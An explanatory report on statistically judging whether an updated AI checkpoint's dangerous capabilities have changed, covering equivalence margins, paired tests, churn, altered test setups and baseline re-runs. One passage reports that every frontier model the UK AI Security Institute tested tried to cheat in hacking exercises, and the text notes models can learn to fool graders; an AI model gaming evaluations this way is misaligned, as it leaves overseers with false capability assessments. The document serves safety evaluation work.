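Anthropic dealt with part of this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Different snapshots from the same training process had different strengths, some in tasks related to weapons and others in hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, the company included the scores of all the snapshots in the report it gave to the people deciding on safeguards. They could then see what an earlier snapshot could do even if the final one was weaker. However, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The published system card mostly gives results for the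 final models, so outside readers got less of this protection.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. If a developer must treat a model as changed until the developer shows otherwise, a weak test leads to more testing or stronger safeguards. If the old assessment stands until somebody shows a change, the release can go ahead after the same weak test.

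#### The precautionary view

Anthropic took the precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that these safeguards also applied if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

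According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the capability threshold that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rely on its earlier finding, but it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It released the model with provisional ASL-3 safeguards, which it could remove later, and continued testing.

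One objection is that nobody can prove a negative. If any remaining doubt counts against a model, the developer will have to repeat every test after every update, and experts will spend their time on trivial changes instead of dangerous ones. The safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, Anthropic expected its new filters to block some legitimate requests.

This objection is strong against a demand for certainty, but Anthropic didn't demand certainty. It ruled out the need for the even stricter ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4, and it kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because that model had not improved enough in the relevant areas. A developer can meet the burden of proof if it only has to rule out a change of a stated size. It can also be cautious about safeguards without repeating every test, as Anthropic was when it released Opus 4 before finishing its evaluation.

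#### The proportionate view

The other position appears in the EU code's recital on proportionality, under which companies need not duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate". The best argument for it is that evidence can remain useful after a developer changes something. If an update only fixes the formatting of tables, January's evaluation of the model's hacking skills is nearly as informative as before, and the developer would learn little by repeating it.

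The weakness is the word "still", which assumes that the model has not materially changed. The developer needs separate evidence of that, and a null result from a test with 40% power provides little. Altman and Bland note that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is good evidence for it, but they question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. They say the importance of looking further depends on how serious the possible harm is and how many people are exposed.

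The code doesn't fully support either side. Elsewhere in the code's recitals, the European Commission endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and asks companies to consider the current trajectory of model development. If recent updates have usually brought large gains, a company should start by assuming it is unlikely that the next one has changed nothing, and will need a stronger test to justify relying on the old assessment.

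#### Comparing the costs

Much of the dispute comes down to the costs of the two possible mistakes. If we assume that a full evaluation would catch a material change, it is worth running when

P(material change) × cost of missing it > cost of the full evaluation

If missing a material change would cost ten times as much as a full evaluation, the developer should run a full evaluation whenever the probability of a material change is above 10%. If it starts with a probability of 50%, a null result from the test with 40% power lowers that to only 39%, so it should still run the full evaluation. A null result from the test with 95% power lowers it to 5%, and the developer can reasonably rely on the previous full evaluation. But if it starts with a probability of 80%, even a null result from the stronger test leaves a 17% chance of a material change, so it should run the full evaluation.

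Nobody knows these costs precisely, and most of the people a missed change would harm don't pay for the evaluation. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold for running a new evaluation too high.

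## Testing two checkpoints for equivalence on the same tasks

An ordinary significance test assumes that two checkpoints are the same and checks whether the data contradict this. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) states, "Equivalence must be demonstrated." An equivalence test requires this because it assumes that the checkpoints differ by at least the margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption.

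The developer first sets the margin, then pairs the results task by task, calculates the difference and its interval, and compares the interval with the margin. This assumes that K1 and K2 were tested on the same tasks with the same prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring, since otherwise the difference would partly reflect the setup.

### Fixing the margin

In January, experts worked with K1 and judged its risk acceptable. The 200 cyber tasks used in September are only a stand-in for that work. The margin is how much the score can change before the January judgement no longer applies.

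Suppose the developer's January report did set a limit of 40% of the tasks for later checkpoints, as in the earlier example. K1 solved 31%, nine points below the limit. A margin of nine would leave no room for weak elicitation or for the next update, so the developer chooses five. This is a judgement, but other people can check the reasons for it. The developer can also compare the margin with results from past models. If two earlier models differed by only four points on these tasks and the experts still found one of them clearly more dangerous, five points is too wide.

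Researchers outside AI safety have justified their margins in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses twice a tolerance it had measured. The translation paper allows three points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators usually disagree by more than that. This last reason would be a bad one for dangerous capabilities, because it would allow a wider margin for a noisier test.

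The equivalence margin also has to be smaller than the change that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests for equivalence within 5%, the smallest effect its rival hypothesis predicts. The paper acknowledges that its result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

Many claims of equivalence don't specify a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one whose weights take up less memory) performs as well as the original. None included a numerical margin set in advance, and ten included no numbers.

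### Pairing the results by task

The totals of 62 and 66 solved tasks leave out which tasks each checkpoint solved. The full record is:

| | K2 solved | K2 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 solved | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| K1 failed | 16 | 122 | 138 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The checkpoints got the same result on 172 tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the other 28. If b is the number that only K1 solved, c the number that only K2 solved, and n the number of tasks, then

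difference d = (c − b)/n = (16 − 12)/200 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √([(b + c)/n − d²]/n) = √([0.14 − 0.0004]/200) = 2.6 percentage points

Without pairing, it was 4.7 points. Pairing reduces it because both checkpoints find mostly the same tasks hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how much this helps:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

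SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and the correlation measures how much the checkpoints tend to succeed on the same tasks. For K1 and K2 it is 0.68. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests. The correlation between two checkpoints of one model will often be near the top of that range or above it.

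Here, pairing helps about as much as tripling the number of tasks. The gain is usually smaller when the models are unrelated. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

The developer can make a paired comparison only if it keeps the result of every task and can match the results across checkpoints. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept 5,000 individual outcomes per condition but did not link them between conditions, so its equivalence test used the averages of three runs. Outside readers usually have even less data. None of the 16 sources in Singh's audit published item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was based on. A reader who sees only "31%" and "33%" has to use the larger, unpaired standard error unless the developer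 also publishes the paired one.

McNemar's test is the standard way to look for a difference in paired results like these. If the checkpoints are equally capable, each of the 28 disagreements is as likely to favor one as the other. For a split of 12 to 16, the test statistic is (16 − 12)²/28, or 0.57, which gives a p-value of about 0.45. By this estimate, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time.

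The p-value of 0.45 is an approximation. The exact value is 0.57, because 28 fair coin tosses split at least this unevenly about 57% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a correction called mid-p because the exact test is too cautious, and this gives 0.46. Under all three calculations, the record contains no good evidence of a difference, but that doesn't establish that K2 is within five points of K1.

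### Comparing the interval with the margin

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the assumption that K2 is better than K1 by at least five points, and the other, that it is worse by at least five. To show equivalence, the developer has to reject both assumptions, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each end has its own 5% risk of error. For K1 and K2, it runs from −2.3 to +6.3, so the test does not show equivalence.

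A developer who is worried only about an increase can drop the lower test. Medical researchers call the one-sided form a non-inferiority test, because they use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means more capable, so the developer tests the upper end of the interval. marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a guide to a statistics package, calls this a "non-superiority" test. The names are easy to mix up, but a standard non-inferiority test on accuracy would show only that K2 has not become much less capable. K2 would pass that test easily, but the result would not help anyone worried about an increase in hacking ability.

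The one-sided 95% upper bound for K2 is

2 + 1.645 × 2.6 ≈ 6.3 percentage points

K2 therefore fails the equivalence test with a margin of five points (p ≈ 0.13) and passes with a margin of ten (p ≈ 0.001). But the pass doesn't help this developer, because ten points above K1's 31% is 41%, which is over the 40% threshold in its January report.

The developer can still claim that K2 is below the 40% line, because K2 scored 33%, with an upper bound of about 38%. The evidence does not support the claim that K2 has changed by less than five points.

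The lower end of the interval is also worth reporting. A large fall in the score isn't dangerous in itself, but it could mean that K2 refuses more often or that one of the tools was broken. In either case, the comparison is weak evidence about capability.

A difference can be statistically significant and still be within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, using a margin of ten points. The difference was statistically significant for four of the models under McNemar's test, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

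With a five-point margin, the developer has shown neither a difference between K1 and K2 nor their equivalence. This is common. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and applied a two-point margin. About 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither. The developer can run more tasks or a full evaluation, but it should not widen the margin after seeing the result.

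### How many tasks the test needs

The developer could have predicted this outcome. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance / (margin − true difference)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The variance is roughly the share of tasks on which the checkpoints disagree, which is 0.14 for K1 and K2. If the true difference is zero and the margin is five points, the developer needs 6.18 × 0.14/0.05², or about 350 tasks. If K2 is really two points better, the true difference is only three points from the margin, and the developer needs about 960 tasks.

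| Margin | One-sided test, true difference 0 | One-sided test, true difference 2 points | Two-sided test, true difference 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 135 | 120 |
| 5 points | 350 | 960 | 480 |
| 3 points | 960 | 8,600 | 1,330 |

With 200 tasks and a five-point margin, K2 had only about a 60% chance of passing the equivalence test even if it was exactly as capable as K1. If it was two points better, still within the margin, the chance was about 30%. So K2's failure is weak evidence that anything has changed.

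Singh publishes similar figures for well-known benchmarks. A typical comparison with a two-point margin needs 1,855 items. The number depends on how often the two models disagree, which is not the same as how hard the questions are. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU needs 2,164 items, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs only 749 because compression changed fewer of its results.

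Singh's figures are too low for the two-sided test they are meant for. The formula gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but a model has to pass both, and the chance of that is about 60% if the true difference is zero. An 80% chance of passing both requires about 39% more items, roughly 2,570 instead of 1,855.

Kotawala describes another easy mistake, this one in calculating how many questions are needed to detect a difference. Many calculators assume two independent groups, and a user may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala examined, this gives about half the correct number. In the worked example, the user would plan for 515 questions instead of 1,028.

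A developer has to estimate the rate of disagreement before the test, perhaps from earlier pairs of checkpoints. Planning for a rate at the high end of past experience is sensible. If K1 and K2 had disagreed on 20% of tasks instead of 14%, the test would have needed about 500 tasks rather than 350. Some developers won't have 350 realistic hacking tasks and will have to accept a wider margin or rely on other evidence.

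### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The formulas so far treat the tasks as independent. But suppose the 200 cyber tasks come from 40 simulated company networks, with five tasks on each. If K2 has learned something about one kind of network, it may do better on all five tasks on a network of that kind, so those five results give the developer less information than results from five unrelated tasks would.

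Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of this. With groups of equal size, a common approximation is

clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is how strongly the differences between the checkpoints are correlated within a group. If r is 0.2, the standard error for K1 and K2 rises from 2.6 to 3.5 points and the upper bound from 6.3 to 7.8. If r is 1, the developer in effect has 40 tasks.

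Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a leaderboard's top ten were too small for the test to resolve reliably. This rose to six after accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects.

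Developers can also reduce the error by running each task several times and averaging the results. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

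The gain from repeating each task can be larger in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks are not equivalent to 1,000 separate tasks, so the developer should average the attempts for each task and use the 200 averages in the paired calculation. Miller also advises against making the model less random to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the error.

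### When nobody solves anything

Suppose that 30 of the 200 tasks simulate a complete attack, and that neither checkpoint solves any of them. The paired formula gives a difference of zero with a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the difference. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and this is the most obvious case in which they fail.

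The developer should calculate the highest true success rate at which K2 would still be reasonably likely to fail all 30 tasks. If the rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the upper bound is about 10%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives approximately the same bound. K1's true rate cannot be below zero, so this is also an upper bound on the increase from K1 to K2.

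Zero successes on 30 tasks would therefore fail to meet a five-point margin. The developer would need 59 tasks without a success to meet it, and 299 to meet a one-point margin. The tasks also have to differ from one another, because if the developer runs one task 30 times, the bound applies only to that task.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Equal scores mean little if hardly any of the tasks could have revealed a change. The formula for success from the first section shows how large this effect can be. With a = 1, suppose a model's capability θ rises from 0 to 1:

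| Difficulty of the tasks | Success before | Success after | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (very easy) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| +5 (very hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

A five-point margin would catch this improvement on the middle set of tasks and miss it on the other two.

Developers can turn a failure into a pass by adding useless tasks. Suppose the developer of K2 adds 200 tasks that are far too hard for either checkpoint. K2 is still ahead by four tasks, but with 400 tasks that lead is only one percentage point, and the upper bound falls from 6.3 to 3.2 points. K2 now meets the five-point margin, although the developer has learned almost nothing new. A margin in percentage points makes sense only for a fixed set of tasks, so the developer should fix the margin and the tasks at the same time.

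Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the same fact to save money. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and it got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model.

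But they were looking for models that had got worse, so a developer looking for new dangerous skills should not copy the method exactly. Questions that the old checkpoint always fails can't reveal a loss, but a new skill would appear there. It is safer to drop tasks that K1 always solves and keep at least some that it always fails.

### Changes behind a steady score

Checkpoints K1 and K2 differ by two points in overall score but get different results on 14% of tasks. This rate is called churn. Some churn is noise, because the same model can get different results on two runs of the same task.

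Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They removed the deliberate randomness from its answers and ran it again on the same hardware, then with different software, fewer chips and an older type of chip. The answers should in theory have stayed the same, but rounding errors flipped the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. The overall score moved by no more than 0.14 points, and their one-sided McNemar tests raised no false alarms in the four cases.

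They then tested compressed versions. A 4-bit version scored 1.7 points lower, and storing some of the model's intermediate results less precisely lowered the score by 0.8 points. The tests flagged both with very small p-values. The smallest loss they highlight is 0.3 points, in a larger model, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Its lowest p-value was 0.025, and because they flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%. Another compressed version changed the result on 8.7% of questions with no sign of an overall loss, so changed results alone don't show that a model is better or worse.

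Singh found that typical churn was about five times the typical change in score. The two scores were identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Marking answers only as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) changed the documents that a question-answering system could consult. One model's score on 100 questions stayed the same, but its answers changed more often than variation between repeated runs could explain.

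#### Item-level change between versions

Updating a model can change its results on individual tasks much more than compressing it does. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, each with an older and a newer version. Every model answered each question ten times. Cacioli then applied to each question a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain.

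Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, doing better on 306 questions and worse on 254. On at least half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or more, which is far too large a change to be noise. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but did worse in law.

The results for the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, are less convincing. The score rose by 1.6 points, and Cacioli reports that 21% of questions changed reliably, but counts a shift of as few as two answers out of ten as reliable. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten answers from the *same* model differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of changed questions for this pair, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

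Cacioli also used the Llama pair to compare the ten-answer method with the common practice of asking each question once. Single answers missed 42% of the questions that the ten-answer method classed as changed. Part of that gap may come from the generous threshold, but a single attempt can't distinguish a model that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 90%.

#### A study that states what its data exclude

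*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) has the best example of how to report such a comparison, though its purpose was different. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained small models to predict whether they could solve a problem, and wanted to know whether this training had changed what the models could actually solve.

The researchers compared models before and after training on 490 mathematics problems and 722 coding problems. Two model sizes, two kinds of training and the two problem sets gave eight comparisons and 4,848 pairs of results. A model counted as able to solve a problem if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The researchers also collected 32 attempts per problem, and used those made before the training to estimate how often two sets of five attempts would disagree if nothing had changed.

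On average, 4.5% of the results changed, compared with the 5.4% the researchers expected from noise. Overall performance was about 1% higher than before. The researchers wrote that their confidence intervals rule out churn of more than about two to three points above the noise, but that smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. This isn't an equivalence test because they didn't set a margin in advance, but readers can compare those figures with their own margin.

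Their measure can miss a real improvement, though, because the improvement can produce less churn than the estimated noise. Suppose the old model solves a problem in 80% of sets of five attempts and the new one solves it in every set. Two tests of the old model would disagree 32% of the time, but the old and new models would disagree only 20% of the time. The researchers partly address this by also testing each problem's success rate over 32 attempts. They found changes in only 32 of the 4,848 pairs, all in coding, but note that this test could miss small changes.

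### Several skills and several risks

The paired record rules out some of the hidden changes that the totals allow. An earlier example supposed that K2 had gone from 16 to 34 solved tasks in finding vulnerabilities while losing ground elsewhere. K2 would then have to solve at least 18 tasks that K1 failed, and it solved only 16. But a smaller shift of the same kind is still possible:

| Skill | Tasks | Both solved | Only K1 | Only K2 | Neither | Difference |
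|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | 80 | 14 | 2 | 11 | 53 | +11 points |
| Other cyber skills | 120 | 36 | 10 | 5 | 69 | −4 points |
| All tasks | 200 | 50 | 12 | 16 | 122 | +2 points |

In this version, K2 passes the equivalence test at a ten-point margin overall but clearly fails it on vulnerabilities, where the upper bound is about 18 points. McNemar's test also shows a difference on vulnerabilities (p ≈ 0.01).

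If a developer wants to claim that no dangerous capability has materially increased, each capability and each area of risk, such as hacking, biology and the automation of AI research, has to pass its own test. The developer doesn't need to make each test stricter, as researchers who run many tests usually must because every extra test adds another chance of a false result. Here, if one area really has changed by more than the margin, the developer can wrongly make the claim only if that area passes by luck, and the chance of that is still at most 5%.

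An unchanged model is more likely to fail when it must pass a separate test in every area. With three independent tests that each have 80% power, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 93% power per test. With a five-point margin, that means about 540 tasks per area instead of 350. A developer may want to combine all the areas into one average because that test is easier to pass, but gains in some areas can then cancel out losses in others.

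Kübler and colleagues offer two ways to look for a change across several benchmarks without relying only on the average. The first finds the benchmark with the largest change relative to its noise, then calculates how often chance would produce a change that large somewhere in the set. The second combines the p-values from all the benchmarks. In their simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when a change affected every benchmark, while looking at the largest change worked best when it affected only one. A developer can reverse these methods to search for increases, but failing to detect one would not show that the checkpoints are equivalent.

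### The Bayesian version

Some evaluators would rather know the probability that K2 has improved by less than the margin. They can calculate this with a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior describing what they believed before the test.

If the prior treats every combination of probabilities for the four outcomes in the paired record as equally likely, there is an 87% probability that K2's improvement is below five points and a more than 99% probability that it is below ten. The first figure is close to one minus the one-sided test's p-value of 0.13, as often happens when the prior contains little information.

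The advantage is that the evaluator can include what she knows about earlier updates. Suppose past updates of this size raised the score by an average of about six points, with a standard deviation of four. Combining this with the September result gives a best estimate of 3.2 points for the improvement, and the probability that it is below five points falls to 79%.

The disadvantage is that a developer could choose a prior that makes large changes look unlikely, so it should publish the prior with the result, and preferably the result under a flat prior too. The developer still needs a margin and must decide in advance what probability is high enough. If it requires 95%, K2 fails with either prior.

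### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

This arithmetic may give a false impression of precision, because nobody knows that an increase of 4.9 points in solved tasks is safe and one of 5.1 points is not. The choice of margin can also decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five language model designs in pairs, using three margins. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent under the strictest margin, and all ten were under the next one.

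At one stage of the audit, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as its margin, and found that up to five of the claims had too little data. Singh later withdrew this analysis, because a reported difference is a result, not a margin, and went back to a margin of two points for every claim. With that margin, only one claim had too little data.

A developer who reports "no material change" without stating a margin has still decided that some differences are too small to matter, and readers can't question that decision if they don't know what it was. Singh sensibly suggests that developers at least state the margin, run the paired test, report the churn next to the net change, say how many tasks the test needed, and publish the result for each item.

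Publishing the upper bound also helps. For K2 this is 6.3 points, roughly the smallest margin it would have met. A regulator who accepts eight points and a critic who insists on three can both compare that number with their own margin. The translation paper similarly reports results for margins of three, five and seven points. Choosing the margin afterwards is still not safe. If the developer of K2 announced a margin of seven points in October, readers would have good reason to suspect that it had chosen the margin to fit the result.

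The objection is partly right, because percentage points are a poor unit for some dangers. One newly solved task may matter more than ten others. If K2 can carry out a complete attack that K1 never managed, a small average change should not reassure the developer. The developer can list such tasks in advance and run a full evaluation if K2 reliably solves any of them, regardless of the average change.

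## Comparing scores when the test setup has changed

The paired comparison of K1 and K2 relied on an unchanged test setup. But evaluators keep improving their tests, and by September the developer will probably have better prompts, newer tools and a list of tasks that turned out to be broken.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, describes a score with an equation that simplifies to

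score = h(θ; p, r, j) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, p the prompts and the software around the model, r the computing budget and j the grader. The function h depends on the version of the test. To infer from two scores that θ has stayed the same, an evaluator has to keep everything else fixed or estimate how the other changes affected the scores.

### What changes between tests

| What changed | When it creates a false rise | When it hides a real rise |
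|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only K2 gets the better prompts | The prompts suit K1 but no longer work on K2 |
| Tools and scaffolding | Only K2 gets the better tools | K2 needs tools that the test lacks |
| Inference budget | K2 gets more time or computing power | Both get a small budget, and K2's new skill needs a large one |
| Fine-tuning for the test | Only K2 gets it | Only K1 gets it |
| Graders | The new grader is more lenient, or K2 has learned to fool it | The new grader is stricter, or marks K2 down for its format |
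| Task versions | The developer removes broken tasks | The developer replaces tasks with harder ones |
| Refusals | The developer tests K2 without its safety training | K2 refuses more often |
| Leaked tasks | The tasks or their answers get into K2's training data | K1 had seen the tasks and K2 had not |

These effects can be much larger than a five-point margin. A scaffold is the program that lets a model work in steps, use tools and see the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, though one of the three also came with different tools. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Opus gained more on the harder tasks than Anthropic's two smaller models did, although Starace had expected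 the most capable models to depend least on their scaffolds.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that a software fault spoiled. When Starace counted those attempts as failures, the gap for Opus was 14 points, so an unnoticed bug could have hidden half of the effect.

Repairing a test can also change the score a lot. In the first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers were faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rescales the old scores to allow for this. If a model can't get credit for a faulty problem, a score of 31% on the old version is equivalent to about 54% on the sound problems.

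Grading can make a model's score too high or too low. Costa cites research in which the same answers got different scores when evaluators replaced the AI model that graded them. In hacking exercises, a model usually proves its success by finding a hidden string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get around the rules when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in such exercises. A grader that checks only for the string will count some of these shortcuts as successes. But finding an unintended way into a system is also a hacking skill, so evaluators should read such attempts before discarding them.

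### Four scores instead of two

Suppose the developer runs both checkpoints under both setups, using the same 200 cyber tasks:

| | Old setup | New setup | Effect of the new setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 31% | 42% | +11 points |
| K2 | 33% | 51% | +18 points |
| Change from K1 to K2 | +2 points | +9 points | +7 points |

The model's score rose by two points under the old setup and by nine under the new one. Both figures can be right if, for example, K2 learned to carry out longer attacks, which the old setup cut off before they could succeed.

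A developer that has only K1's old score (31%) and K2's new one (51%) can't tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from the new test setup and how much from a difference between the models. If K1 would also have scored 51% under the new setup, the whole gap comes from the setup. If K1 would still have scored 31%, the whole gap reflects what K2 can do that K1 can't.

Even with all four scores, the developer can divide the gap in two ways. Comparing the models under the old setup attributes 2 points to the model and 18 to the setup, while comparing them under the new setup attributes 9 to the model and 11 to the setup. The developer could average the two results and attribute 5.5 points to the model, but the models don't differ by 5.5 points under either setup. To judge the risk, the developer should use the 9-point difference if attackers could build something as good as the new setup.

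If the checkpoints disagree on 20% of the tasks under the new setup, the 90% interval for the nine-point rise runs from about 4 to 14 points. K2 has almost certainly improved, and it fails the equivalence test with a five-point margin. The seven-point difference between the two setups' results could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), because its standard error is about four points if we treat the two comparisons as independent. As with the margin, the developer should decide before the test which setup will count.

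### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Researchers argued over a case of this kind in 2023, after *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first results, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many users took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

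In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime. Suppose a model can't tell primes from composite numbers and answers "prime" with probability q whatever the number is. Its accuracy is q on primes, 1 − q on composite numbers, and 50% on an equal mixture. A change in q can therefore move the score on primes from nearly 100% to nearly zero without any change in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour and that the paper contained no evidence that the model had become less capable.

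The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A change in guessing alone can't explain this, because a model that only guessed would have scored about 50% both times. But the critics had used only composites that were products of two primes, with no factor below 30, while the revised test drew on all composites in its range, including even numbers. The March version may have scored higher only because it was good at spotting the easy composites.

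Chen and colleagues also varied the prompt, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| GPT-4 version | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 points |
| June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 points |
| Change | −8.6 points | −32.9 points | |

The June version did not follow the instruction. Its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 in March. Most of the fall therefore came from one prompt that had stopped working, and nobody showed that the June version could not reason through the problem with a different prompt. The paper's programming test had a similar weakness. It checked only whether the model's output would run unedited, so it failed the June version for adding explanatory text around its code.

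If the same thing happened in a test of dangerous capabilities, the model would look safer than it was. An evaluator who sees scores fall, or stay the same when training should have raised them, needs to check that the old prompts still work.

The critics also expected capabilities to stay largely the same between versions because developers don't repeat pre-training. That argument is less reliable now that developers use post-training to add skills as well as to change behaviour.

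### Rerunning the baseline

The best remedy for a changed setup is a baseline re-run, in which the developer tests K1 again under September's setup. K1 then scores 42%, as the table shows, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 9. The developer has already built the tests, so the re-run mostly requires extra computing time. The developer does need to keep K1's weights and software that can still run them.

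Testing K2 under the old setup is useful too, and sometimes requires no new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran models on hacking exercises, recorded the cost of each attempt, and then worked out which attempts would have succeeded under a lower spending limit. If the only change is a larger budget, K2's developer can do the same. This assumes that K2 had no information about its budget, since it might have planned a shorter attempt if given a lower limit.

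Educational testers have faced this problem for decades. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, advises the board that oversees the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of American pupils. He describes three kinds of "bridge study" for moving from an old test to a new one:

- **Bronze:** the new test includes a small number of old questions.
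- **Silver:** pupils take both the old test and the new one at the later date.
- **Gold:** pupils take both tests at both dates.

If the two tests turn out to measure different things, a silver study still gives the change on the old test, and the new test starts a new record. A gold study gives the change on both tests. School testers have to plan a gold study in advance, because children who were nine two years ago are now eleven, but a developer that has kept K1 can get the missing score at any time.

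In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds on the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) fell by more than seemed plausible in two years. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) could not rule out changes in the assessment as the cause, and wrote that the effect of those changes "cannot be estimated from existing data". Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, attributes the fall to the changed procedures. NAEP has since used a separate long-term test with the same booklets and procedures each time.

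In January 2026, METR carried out a large baseline re-run of its "time horizon" estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced new tasks and new software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had older estimates. Some of the other models were left out because they were no longer publicly available, and some because they would have needed major changes to the software.

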